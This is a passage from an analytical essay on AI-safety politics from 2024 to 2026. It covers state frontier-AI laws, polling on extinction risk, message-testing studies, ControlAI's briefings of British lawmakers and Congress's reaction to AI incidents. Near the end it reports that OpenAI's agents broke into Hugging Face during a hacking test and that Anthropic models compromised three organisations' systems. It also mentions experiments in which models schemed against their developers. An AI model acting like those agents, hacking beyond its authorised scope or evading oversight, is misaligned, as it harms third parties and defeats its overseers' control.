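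The state did address his third objection. When he vetoed the bill, he announced that Li and other experts would help the state develop rules, starting with an analysis of frontier models and their capabilities, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Their report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and third-party assessments. It treated extreme risks as worth preparing for despite incomplete evidence, and cited tobacco and fossil fuel companies as examples of businesses that had known more about their products' dangers than they told the public.

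Wiener then rewrote SB 53 around the report. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* described the bill as an attempt to turn the recommendations into law, and the act itself refers to "the Governor's California Report on Frontier AI Policy". Newsom could sign it as the result of a process he had started, led partly by someone who had opposed SB 1047, without conceding that the sponsors of that earlier bill had been right.

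The legislature cut the bill further before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version set the threshold at more than 100 people dead or injured and required companies to have independent audits from 2030. The final version lowered the threshold to 50, which covers more disasters, but dropped the audits.

### Why two bills cannot isolate the effect of words

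Between Newsom's two decisions, Wiener removed the strictest duties and changed how he presented the bill, the experts published their report, and some of the largest companies stopped fighting the bill. Any of these might have been enough to change Newsom's decision, and they also affected each other. The companies probably eased their opposition because Wiener had removed the strictest duties, and the experts' report gave him a reason to talk about transparency.

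National politics had changed as well. Newsom had cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks in his veto message. By September 2025, the Trump administration had renamed and redirected that institute, and Congress had considered and dropped a ten-year ban on state AI rules. Regardless of how Wiener worded his proposals, the case for state action was stronger than it had been a year earlier.

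To separate the effect of sponsors' arguments from the effect of what their bills required, we would need the two missing combinations, a strict bill that sponsors defended in familiar terms and a mild one that they defended by warning of disaster. New York and Illinois come fairly close to these combinations.

New York's RAISE Act began as a strict bill, which Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) describes as inspired by SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of such harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

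The RAISE Act's Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, defended it in familiar terms, asking in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025) whether parents would let a child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags. Opponents replied that the bill would burden the state's start-ups. A supporter answered in *RTFB the RAISE Act* that none of the 9,000 start-ups they mentioned would have to do anything, because the bill imposed duties only on companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models.

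New York's bill lost its strict duties despite the seatbelt comparison. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. She objected that the original version would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to technology industry pressure on sponsors who wanted stronger rules.

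The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced nearly the whole act with California's. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains no ban on risky releases, and its largest penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original sums. But it creates a permanent office to administer the law and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. As in California, the weaker law refers more openly to loss of control. The June version mentioned evasion of control only as something to test for, while the amended version lists it among the ways a catastrophe could happen.

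Illinois is closer to the other missing case. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315 in the state senate, spoke of confronting "the catastrophic risks associated with the systems" in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, called the bill protection against AI's "most catastrophic risks". The Daily Herald reported that it passed the House 110 to 0, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Senate Republicans also described it in neutral to friendly terms in Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

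The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* used California's definition of catastrophic risk, and most of the duties came from California and New York. Illinois legislators added a duty that neither state has: large developers must pay for an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The same article dates Governor JB Pritzker's signature to 6 July.

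These cases suggest that what a law required mattered more than how alarming its sponsors sounded. Hochul weakened a strict bill despite the everyday comparison used to argue for it, while a milder bill in Illinois passed unanimously even though its sponsors talked about catastrophe. The evidence is limited because Illinois acted last, when companies were already preparing to meet similar rules elsewhere. The Illinois sponsors also did not argue that AI could cause extinction, so we do not know whether a mild bill could pass if its sponsors made that argument.

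### Would these laws reduce the risk?

The state laws require developers to assess the danger from models they use only inside the company, including the danger that those models get around oversight, and to send the state regular summaries. This matters to people who fear loss of control, because the danger may come before release. The laws also forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. California protects employees who report serious dangers and bars companies from using contracts to silence them.

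Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states' laws together form a de facto national standard, since developers will offer the same models everywhere. There is also an older dispute about whether passing a weak law first makes a stronger one harder to get. California dropped audits in 2025 and Illinois required them less than a year later, which is modest evidence that it does not.

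The remaining gaps are serious, though, for someone who thinks a superintelligent system would kill everyone. The company chooses the level of capability at which it considers a model dangerous and the precautions it will take. It can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification. A fine would be useless after a disaster that nobody survived, and the largest penalty in California is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company that has to publish a framework.

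SB 1047 would have done more, but less than either side sometimes suggested. It would have forbidden unreasonably risky releases but not the training of ever more capable models, and the developer would have judged first whether a release was too risky. Its shutdown duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control, so it would have helped little if a model had already copied itself elsewhere. MIRI wants governments to halt development before such a model exists, and none of these measures comes close to that.

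Europe's rules go further than the American ones because the Commission can restrict a model as well as fine its developer. But it would need to learn of the danger in time and be willing to confront a powerful company. If a California official reads in a confidential summary that a model has been evading its developer's oversight, the official can warn the governor or the federal government, but SB 53 doesn't let the official make the company switch the model off.

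## What the public believes and what moves it

Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reported four days before the midterm elections that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. No American law would stop a company from trying. Legislators may be ignoring what voters want, but people can also tell a pollster that they oppose something without caring enough to vote on it. Most polls measure belief, but legislators have more reason to worry about salience, meaning how much voters care about an issue.

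### Four polls and one worry

In the autumn of 2026, several pollsters asked Americans whether AI might destroy humanity, and their headline figures seem to conflict. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73 percent of adults were concerned about human survival. In a poll for *Politico*, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Reuters/Ipsos found that 62 percent of voters thought AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future. But only 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction in an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reprints ABC's report with details of the method.

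| Poll, 2026 | Who answered | What pollsters asked about | Strong answers | Strong and moderate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | US adults | Concern that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% "very concerned" | 73% |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 US adults, online | The risk that advanced AI will eventually destroy humanity | 37% "almost certain" or "significant" | 63% |
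| Reuters/Ipsos, autumn | US voters | Whether AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future | – | 62% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 US adults, from a randomly recruited panel | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" | – |

The polls disagree much less when we compare equivalent answers. In the three polls with an option for strong concern, between 33 and 38 percent of respondents chose it, and between 62 and 73 percent chose either strong or moderate concern. About a third of Americans seem to be seriously worried about AI ending humanity, and nearly another third seem to be mildly worried.

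The questions also call for different judgments. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5 percent chance that AI will kill everyone. She could tell Quinnipiac that she is very concerned, because the loss would be so large, and tell Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control. But she would probably not tell ABC that the risk is high, since she doesn't expect it to happen. Her answers are consistent, and they follow the reasoning that Price recommends for unlikely disasters.

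ABC's respondents also rated extinction as one item in a list. Of those respondents, 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 percent that it would eliminate many jobs, 62 percent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 54 percent that it would increase inequality. Hacking by AI had been in the news all summer, and extinction may have seemed a smaller risk beside a danger that had already arrived than it would have in a separate question.

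The polls fairly consistently show that people worry more about humans using AI to cause harm than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose AI agents acting by themselves. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most of the 2,051 adults surveyed in September worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use it to harm others. Advocates who talk about loss of control are therefore describing a danger that most people worry about, but less than they worry about misuse.

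Wording matters just as much when pollsters ask what to do about AI. In the *Politico* poll, 48 percent said AI was good enough already and that developers should pause, while 31 percent wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac offered four choices, including a middle one. Only 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News found very few people who wanted to stop AI completely, so MIRI's opponents could cite its poll while MIRI cited *Politico*'s.

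Slowing AI development is much more popular than stopping it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent said that a slowdown would be a good thing and 13 percent that it would be bad (*Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, The Straits Times). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64 percent held that view in October. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But most people also told CBS News that America must develop AI faster than China. Pollsters rarely make respondents choose between these goals. When Reuters/Ipsos did, 73 percent said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly than to stay ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 percent said the opposite.

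### Little change overall since 2023

The Reuters/Ipsos figure had hardly changed in a year. In August 2025, before the incidents and resignations of 2026, about the same share of people said that AI could endanger humanity's future. The comparison is rough because the later figure is for voters, while the August 2025 poll covered 4,446 adults. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports that 71 percent of those adults feared AI would put too many people out of work permanently, and 77 percent feared it could stir up political chaos. So extinction was already a common worry in 2025, though not the most common one.

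Pew Research Center has the longest series. Every year since 2021 it has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The question does not mention extinction. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives these percentages for people who were more concerned than excited, counting independents with the party they lean towards:

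| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Republicans | 45 | 45 | 59 | 55 | 50 | 49 |
| Democrats | 31 | 31 | 46 | 46 | 51 | 56 |

Concern rose 14 points nationally between 2022 and 2023, and by the same amount or slightly more in both parties. This series doesn't show how much of an effect the extinction warnings had as opposed to ChatGPT. The national figure has since stayed within two points of its 2023 level.

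Pew's latest survey was in June, before the most alarming incidents, but later polls show little effect from them. The share of people who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September. That was the highest figure since the pollsters first asked in March, but with 1,277 respondents, a three-point rise could easily be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Most people had noticed the news, since 69 percent told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown.

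A flat percentage can hide a change in how strongly people feel. Someone who was mildly worried in 2025 and is badly frightened now counts the same in both polls. If 62 percent of voters already think AI could endanger humanity, a further scare may mostly affect people in that 62 percent, and a question that measures only agreement won't detect their increased fear.

### A party gap that has changed direction

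The national figure also does not show that Democrats have become more worried than Republicans. Republicans were the more worried party by 14 points in 2021 and 13 in 2023. By 2025 the parties were level, which is why the Pew figures that Gold cited made the issue look nonpartisan, but the gap was reversing. In June 2026 Democrats were more worried by seven points.

Concern rose among liberal Democrats from 45 percent in 2023 to 63 percent and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. It didn't change significantly among moderates in either party.

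Worry about extinction changed in a similar but more lopsided way. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. Conservatives stayed about as worried about AI ending humanity even as they became less worried about AI in daily life, at least in Pew's surveys.

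Conservatives' concern about extinction hasn't fallen, which is evidence against the argument that extinction warnings made AI a partisan subject. We would expect it to have fallen if Republicans had come to see extinction as a left-wing obsession. Liberals don't seem to have been responding mainly to arguments about extinction either, because they became more worried about other things too. The share of Democrats who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58 percent in 2024 to 75 percent in 2026, while the share of Republicans went from 70 to 68 percent.

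A more likely cause is that President Trump made AI his project, promoting it as an economic priority and calling the warnings a hoax. In the ABC poll, 92 percent of Democrats disapproved of how he was handling AI. People with strong party loyalties usually notice such cues first, which would explain why Pew found so little movement among moderates. None of the polls here tests that explanation directly.

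The partisan gap also depends on the question. In the ABC poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The gap was wider for AI's risks in general, which 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called very serious in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But CBS News found that views of AI did not closely follow party. In the *Politico* poll, 17 percent on both the left and the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, as Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) pointed out to its conservative readers. The two sides differed mainly in the share who called the risk significant, 26 percent on the left and 17 percent on the right.

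One poll from earlier in the year showed the opposite partisan pattern. Fox News surveyed 1,004 registered voters between 28 February and 2 March and found that 52 percent were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Republicans (58 percent) and very conservative voters (63 percent) were among the most worried. The wording may partly explain this, since "take control" could suggest an overbearing government or company as easily as a rogue machine. Figures for small subgroups are also erratic. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Republicans had already dismissed the danger by early 2026.

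A Republican legislator who favors regulating AI faces less opposition from her party's voters than from its leaders. In an ABC poll, 54 percent of Republicans said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and in a *Politico* poll, 44 percent of Trump voters said they wanted a pause. The parties now differ in how much they worry about AI, but a large share of Republican voters still wants more regulation.

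### Worry is common and salience is low

Taken literally, the *Politico* poll means that 17 percent of American adults, or about 45 million people, think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity. Very few of them act as if they believe this. Some probably chose the most dramatic answer and forgot about it, since answering a poll commits them to nothing. Others may believe it but think they can't do anything about it.

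To measure salience, pollsters have to ask people to compare AI with other problems. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in America, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet in various polls from around that time, about 60 percent of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that when the public gives an issue so little weight, lobbyists and officials settle the policy among themselves. The history of SB 53 and the RAISE Act fits that argument fairly well.

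By November 2026 AI had become an election issue through data centres, the large buildings full of computers where companies train and run their models. In exit polls, over half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat whom the cryptocurrency industry had campaigned against in 2024, won a Senate seat after making data centres central to his campaign. Reason titled its article on the election *It was a data center election after all* (2026).

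That headline is slightly overstated. Voters could name many major factors but only one most important issue. They most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy, according to CBS News's general report on the exit polls (2026). About nine in ten called the cost of living and corruption major factors. Data centres mattered to many voters, but few seem to have voted mainly because of them.

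It is also uncertain how much this reflects fear of AI itself. People who thought AI did more harm than good were more likely to oppose a data centre nearby, so a general dislike of AI may play some part. But CBS News found earlier in the year that people worried about the effects on the environment and local resources. In August, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reported that opposition had climbed sharply, while the share of Americans who expected AI to affect the country badly over the next decade was still 39 percent, as it had been in the spring. Demand for regulation had not grown either. Something other than a worse opinion of AI must have caused most of the increase in opposition.

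Data centres are an easier political issue than extinction. People can see and hear a data centre, and they know roughly how it affects the neighbourhood. They can also ask a council to refuse permission for one, whereas voters who fear superintelligence have no equally obvious authority to complain to.

Advocates who fear extinction might still hope that enough communities refuse data centres to slow AI progress somewhat, since companies need them to train larger models. But companies could build elsewhere, and officials could satisfy many of the objectors by making data centres quieter and reducing their water use, which would not stop the data centres from training the same models.

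### Which messages people found most compelling

Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners should stop asking the public to worry about extinction and talk about jobs and children instead. Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to interest the public in the risks of AI. Their co-authors come from Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.

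They tested their advice on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw 15 screens of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling message on each screen.

Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling. It forces people to choose, whereas respondents who rate messages one at a time often give them all high marks. Each person saw 15 screens of four messages, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3.3 times per person (60 ÷ 18), and respondents judged each one roughly 3,500 times in all. If nobody had any preference, each message would be picked as best a quarter of the times it appeared and as worst a quarter of the time. A message that people pick as best more often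 than as worst has a positive score.

| Theme | Result |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest average |
| Children | Also high, and the most consistent across its three messages |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest, with most support from Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | More often least compelling, though it did best with people aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | More often least compelling, mostly because of one unpopular message |
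| Existential risk | Lowest average |

Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth of six. The abstract slightly overstates the detailed results when it says that existential risk was the weakest theme "across all demographics".

The test measures which messages people consider most persuasive, because respondents only chose between sentences. Trippenbach and colleagues say it shows which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but people can easily be wrong about what would get them to act.

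In their own focus groups, participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. So jobs, the theme with the highest score, may be a poor way to get people to write to a legislator. The children's theme looks safer, because people already expect the government to protect children and its three messages did about equally well.

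The method also ranks the six themes without measuring how effective any of them was, including jobs, which came first. No participants saw just one message or none at all, so we cannot tell whether the extinction messages, which came last, put people off, had no effect, or worked slightly less well than the others.

Three messages are a small sample of what an advocate could say about extinction. In the mental health theme, one message about an AI therapist pulled the average down, while the other two averaged about zero. Better-written messages about existential risk might also do better, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the style.

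The organisations behind the study have an interest in its conclusion, since they want to run campaigns of the kind it recommends. They also spend much of the paper arguing for that conclusion before presenting the test. But they believe the risk of extinction is real and write that warnings about it moved them to act. They would presumably have been glad to find that the same warnings worked on everyone else, which makes the result somewhat more credible.

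### Why extinction might fail to persuade

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for the poor result. People defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing them. They underestimate exponential growth, so machines that rapidly improve themselves seem unrealistic. And they pay more attention to information they can connect with their own lives, which is hard with a disaster nobody has experienced.

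The first reason, that people dismiss the idea of extinction in self-defence, is hard to reconcile with the polls, in which 73 percent say that it concerns them. The third fits better, because on that account people accept that the danger exists and then go back to thinking about their children's school.

*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a possible counterexample. Trippenbach and colleagues credit it with changing opinion and policy. Nuclear war also threatened everyone, and nobody had lived through a full one. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If so, an extinction warning can work once people have seen something like a smaller version of the disaster.

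They also cite Google searches for "AI extinction", which stayed extremely low after the statement of May 2023 and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot. The news of his death apparently raised interest in regulation more than years of warnings about extinction had. But few people who had just read the statement would have searched for the exact words "AI extinction", and search data doesn't show what people did next.

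### Belief, support and action

The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and in *AI X-risk in the news* found that extinction messages do change what people believe, at least immediately afterwards. These results are compatible with the Seismic study, because a warning about extinction can convince someone that the danger is real and still seem less compelling to her than a warning about her job.

None of these three studies measured support for a particular law. The large majorities in favour of safety standards and a slowdown come from ordinary polls, in which everyone heard the same question, so they cannot show which argument produced the support. To find out, researchers could give randomly chosen groups an extinction message, a message about children or no message, and then ask all of them to sign the same petition. The petition would need to seek the same law each time, because a message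 about children could win signatures for limits on companion chatbots without helping anyone who wants to stop superintelligence.

Trippenbach and colleagues expect anger about everyday harms to create demand for measures that also reduce the larger risks. It might, if people come to distrust AI companies in general and ask for independent inspection. But their strategy is weakest against the objection, raised in 2023, that legislators may fix only the harm voters complain about, and the message test does not answer it.

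Averages can also obscure the people who matter most to a campaign. Suppose a warning about extinction bores 990 people out of 1,000 but persuades the other ten to spend their evenings organising, while a warning about jobs gets 300 to agree. The jobs warning would do better in any test like Seismic's, but the extinction warning might build a stronger movement. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that people in the AI safety community are unusual in responding to warnings of death by getting to work. They rightly treat this as a reason not to use such warnings on the public, but a campaign needs organisers as well as sympathetic voters. In their five-country survey, they also looked for small groups that were more ready than average to act, including educated city-dwellers who use AI eagerly and worry about it acutely.

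Who delivers the warning may matter too. About half of respondents in the *Politico* poll thought that AI executives who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. Yet Quinnipiac found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people evidently accept the executives' warning but don't want to leave the problem to them, which helps advocates of regulation more than it helps the companies.

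Respondents took the Seismic test a year ago, before AI agents broke into a real company and well-known researchers resigned in protest. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example. In October 2025 most people could think of a teenager whom a chatbot had harmed, but their examples of machines escaping human control came mainly from films.

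## Whether arguments or incidents move legislators

The examples available to legislators were hardly any better than those available to the public. Advocates could tell them about laboratory experiments and the opinions of famous scientists, but had no case to cite of AI agents escaping a test and attacking a company until OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026. We can therefore roughly compare what advocates achieved by argument alone with what legislators did after an incident.

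### Briefing British politicians

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. Its policy adviser, Leticia García Martínez, briefed more than 70 politicians in Britain between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. A little over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) says that one in three then publicly backed the group's campaign statement, which mentions extinction.

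The statement says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called for reducing the risk of extinction to be a global priority. It says that specialised AI helps science and the economy, but that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It concludes that Britain should keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

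ControlAI's statement is easier to sign than it sounds. The sentence about extinction reports what other people have said, so signatories need not say how likely they think it is. The second point presents the danger as a matter of national security, and the third is a request for something Labour had already promised in its manifesto. So although ControlAI used the word "extinction", much of its statement fit existing policy priorities. Even so, the MPs and staff who saw it beforehand wrongly predicted that nobody would sign it.

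García Martínez advises against opening with the bare claim that AI could cause human extinction, because the politician will ask how, and an adviser from a small campaign group has little authority of her own. She recommends starting with the 2023 extinction statement and handing over the list of signatories. She would explain who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were, point out the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and let the politician read the rest of the list, where some noticed Bill Gates's name.

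She explained what worried these people only after this. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they train an AI model on large amounts of data and understand little of what results, which ControlAI summarises as "grown, not built". Companies are also turning these models into agents that act with little supervision. Once the listener understood this, she could describe experiments in which models schemed against their developers. She compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers must show that their products are safe. She also brought polls and newspaper articles, and politicians often asked to keep the articles.

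So even ControlAI's arguments relied heavily on authority. Many listeners probably could not judge the technical explanation in a 45-minute meeting, but they could see who had signed the statement.

Some objected that executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez replied that Hinton had left Google to speak freely and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. A staff member said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". One politician assumed that a company's board would stop any project with an unacceptable risk.

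Most of these politicians had no settled view of AI. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent were only somewhat familiar with it, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. MPs typically had three to five staff, many of whom dealt with constituents' problems. García Martínez's later account, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, adds that a politician's party made less difference to the meeting than whether they had a background in computing or had worked on other problems that need international cooperation. She also quotes an American advocate who in 2025 met a member of Congress who did not know that people can't simply read how a language model works.

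These are one advocate's impressions, and the success rate has weaknesses. ControlAI counted its own successes and had no comparison group. García Martínez at first sought out politicians who were interested in AI. She later wrote to many others, but those who agreed to meet her were presumably more curious than those who ignored her. She rightly distrusts polite compliments and counts signatures instead, but signing is much easier for a politician than voting against their own party.

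ControlAI could have tested its method fairly cheaply by drawing lots to decide which politicians to approach first. After three months, it could have compared how many politicians in the approached group and in the group still waiting had asked ministers about superintelligence. It could also have tested whether mentioning extinction helped by giving half of the briefings on cyberattacks instead.

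### From signatures to a bill

By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings, and more than 100 politicians had signed. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) puts the success rate in Britain at about one in two. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, also says the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries by March. ControlAI has since raised that figure to more than 300.

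*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post by lgonza on an effective altruism forum, gives the most detailed figures. By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 of them in Westminster, after more than 160 meetings. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff had briefed 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 congressional offices, in about nine months. The post gives no American success rate.

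By early 2026, legislators were no longer responding to arguments alone, so the rise from one in three to one in two does not necessarily mean that the arguments had improved. García Martínez says that winning support became much easier after the first 40 or 50 signatures, because supporters introduced their colleagues and signing seemed less risky. She also credits two outside causes, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress.

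The forum post compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI gained about 94 signatories a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned from 2011 for a referendum on leaving the European Union, gained 87 MPs in its first year with far better connections and strong public support. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, gained about 45 politicians a year. But the campaigns asked for quite different commitments. Both of the post's writers also belong to a group that works with ControlAI, a conflict of interest they declare. They acknowledge that the People's Pledge contributed to a constitutional change, while ControlAI had not yet changed any law.

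It had put the subject on Parliament's agenda before the summer's incidents. In January 2026 the House of Lords held two debates that touched on superintelligence, one about an international moratorium. In February the Labour peer Lord Hunt called for such a moratorium in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. The next month Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it.

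On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that ControlAI drafted it. The bill defines superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage Britain's security because it can neutralise or get around the authorities. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

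Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* explains that bills from individual MPs rarely become law and that the government had rejected a kill switch. The Commons was due to debate Sobel's bill on 13 November, but without ministers' support it was unlikely to get much further.

ControlAI had mostly persuaded people who could raise the subject but not decide policy on it. The 93 signatories in Westminster were split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs, or 7 percent of the Commons. lgonza shows from official records that ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, while ControlAI had about one.

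### The American autumn of 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test of hacking skills. Hundreds of agents had coordinated with each other. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations' systems.

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members introduced bills on kill switches and on independent assessments of AI companies. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) linked this bill and Sobel's to growing fears that AI systems would escape human control.

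In the second week of September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned on X that, in the view of its own developers, superintelligence could kill everyone before the decade was over. The warning spread very widely. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes what followed in Congress on Wednesday 9 September alone:

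- Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, proposed a special session on AI.
- Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, called for a new federal agency and supported kill switches.
- Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted urgent talks with China about safety rules and testing.
- Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face.

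By then, dozens of lawmakers were promoting proposals. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said on television, "This is scary stuff."

On 12 September Dario Amodei called for slower development of AI capabilities in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with him. The next day Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, said that "Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping". A group of House Democrats had already asked the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to keep the House in session until it passed safeguards. In their letter, quoted in a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted, they imagined a post-apocalyptic history book called "Why Congress Slept".

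Johnson refused. He said rushing to regulate AI would lose the race with China, and suggested a private meeting with the companies. President Trump wrote on 14 September that the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world was a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. He asked when the leaders of any industry had ever requested regulation that could bankrupt them.

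The House had only that week left before it adjourned for the election. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, reported that the chance to act before the midterms was essentially gone, although a few senators were still trying. The House adjourned without passing a law.

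On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the heads of six large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It relies mainly on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, an approach Trump called "self-policing". It leaves room for later regulation. The accord gave the companies' warnings some official recognition but put no legal duty on the companies.

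*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues think voters gave Congress a mandate to deal with AI. In one exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but the question combined the two.

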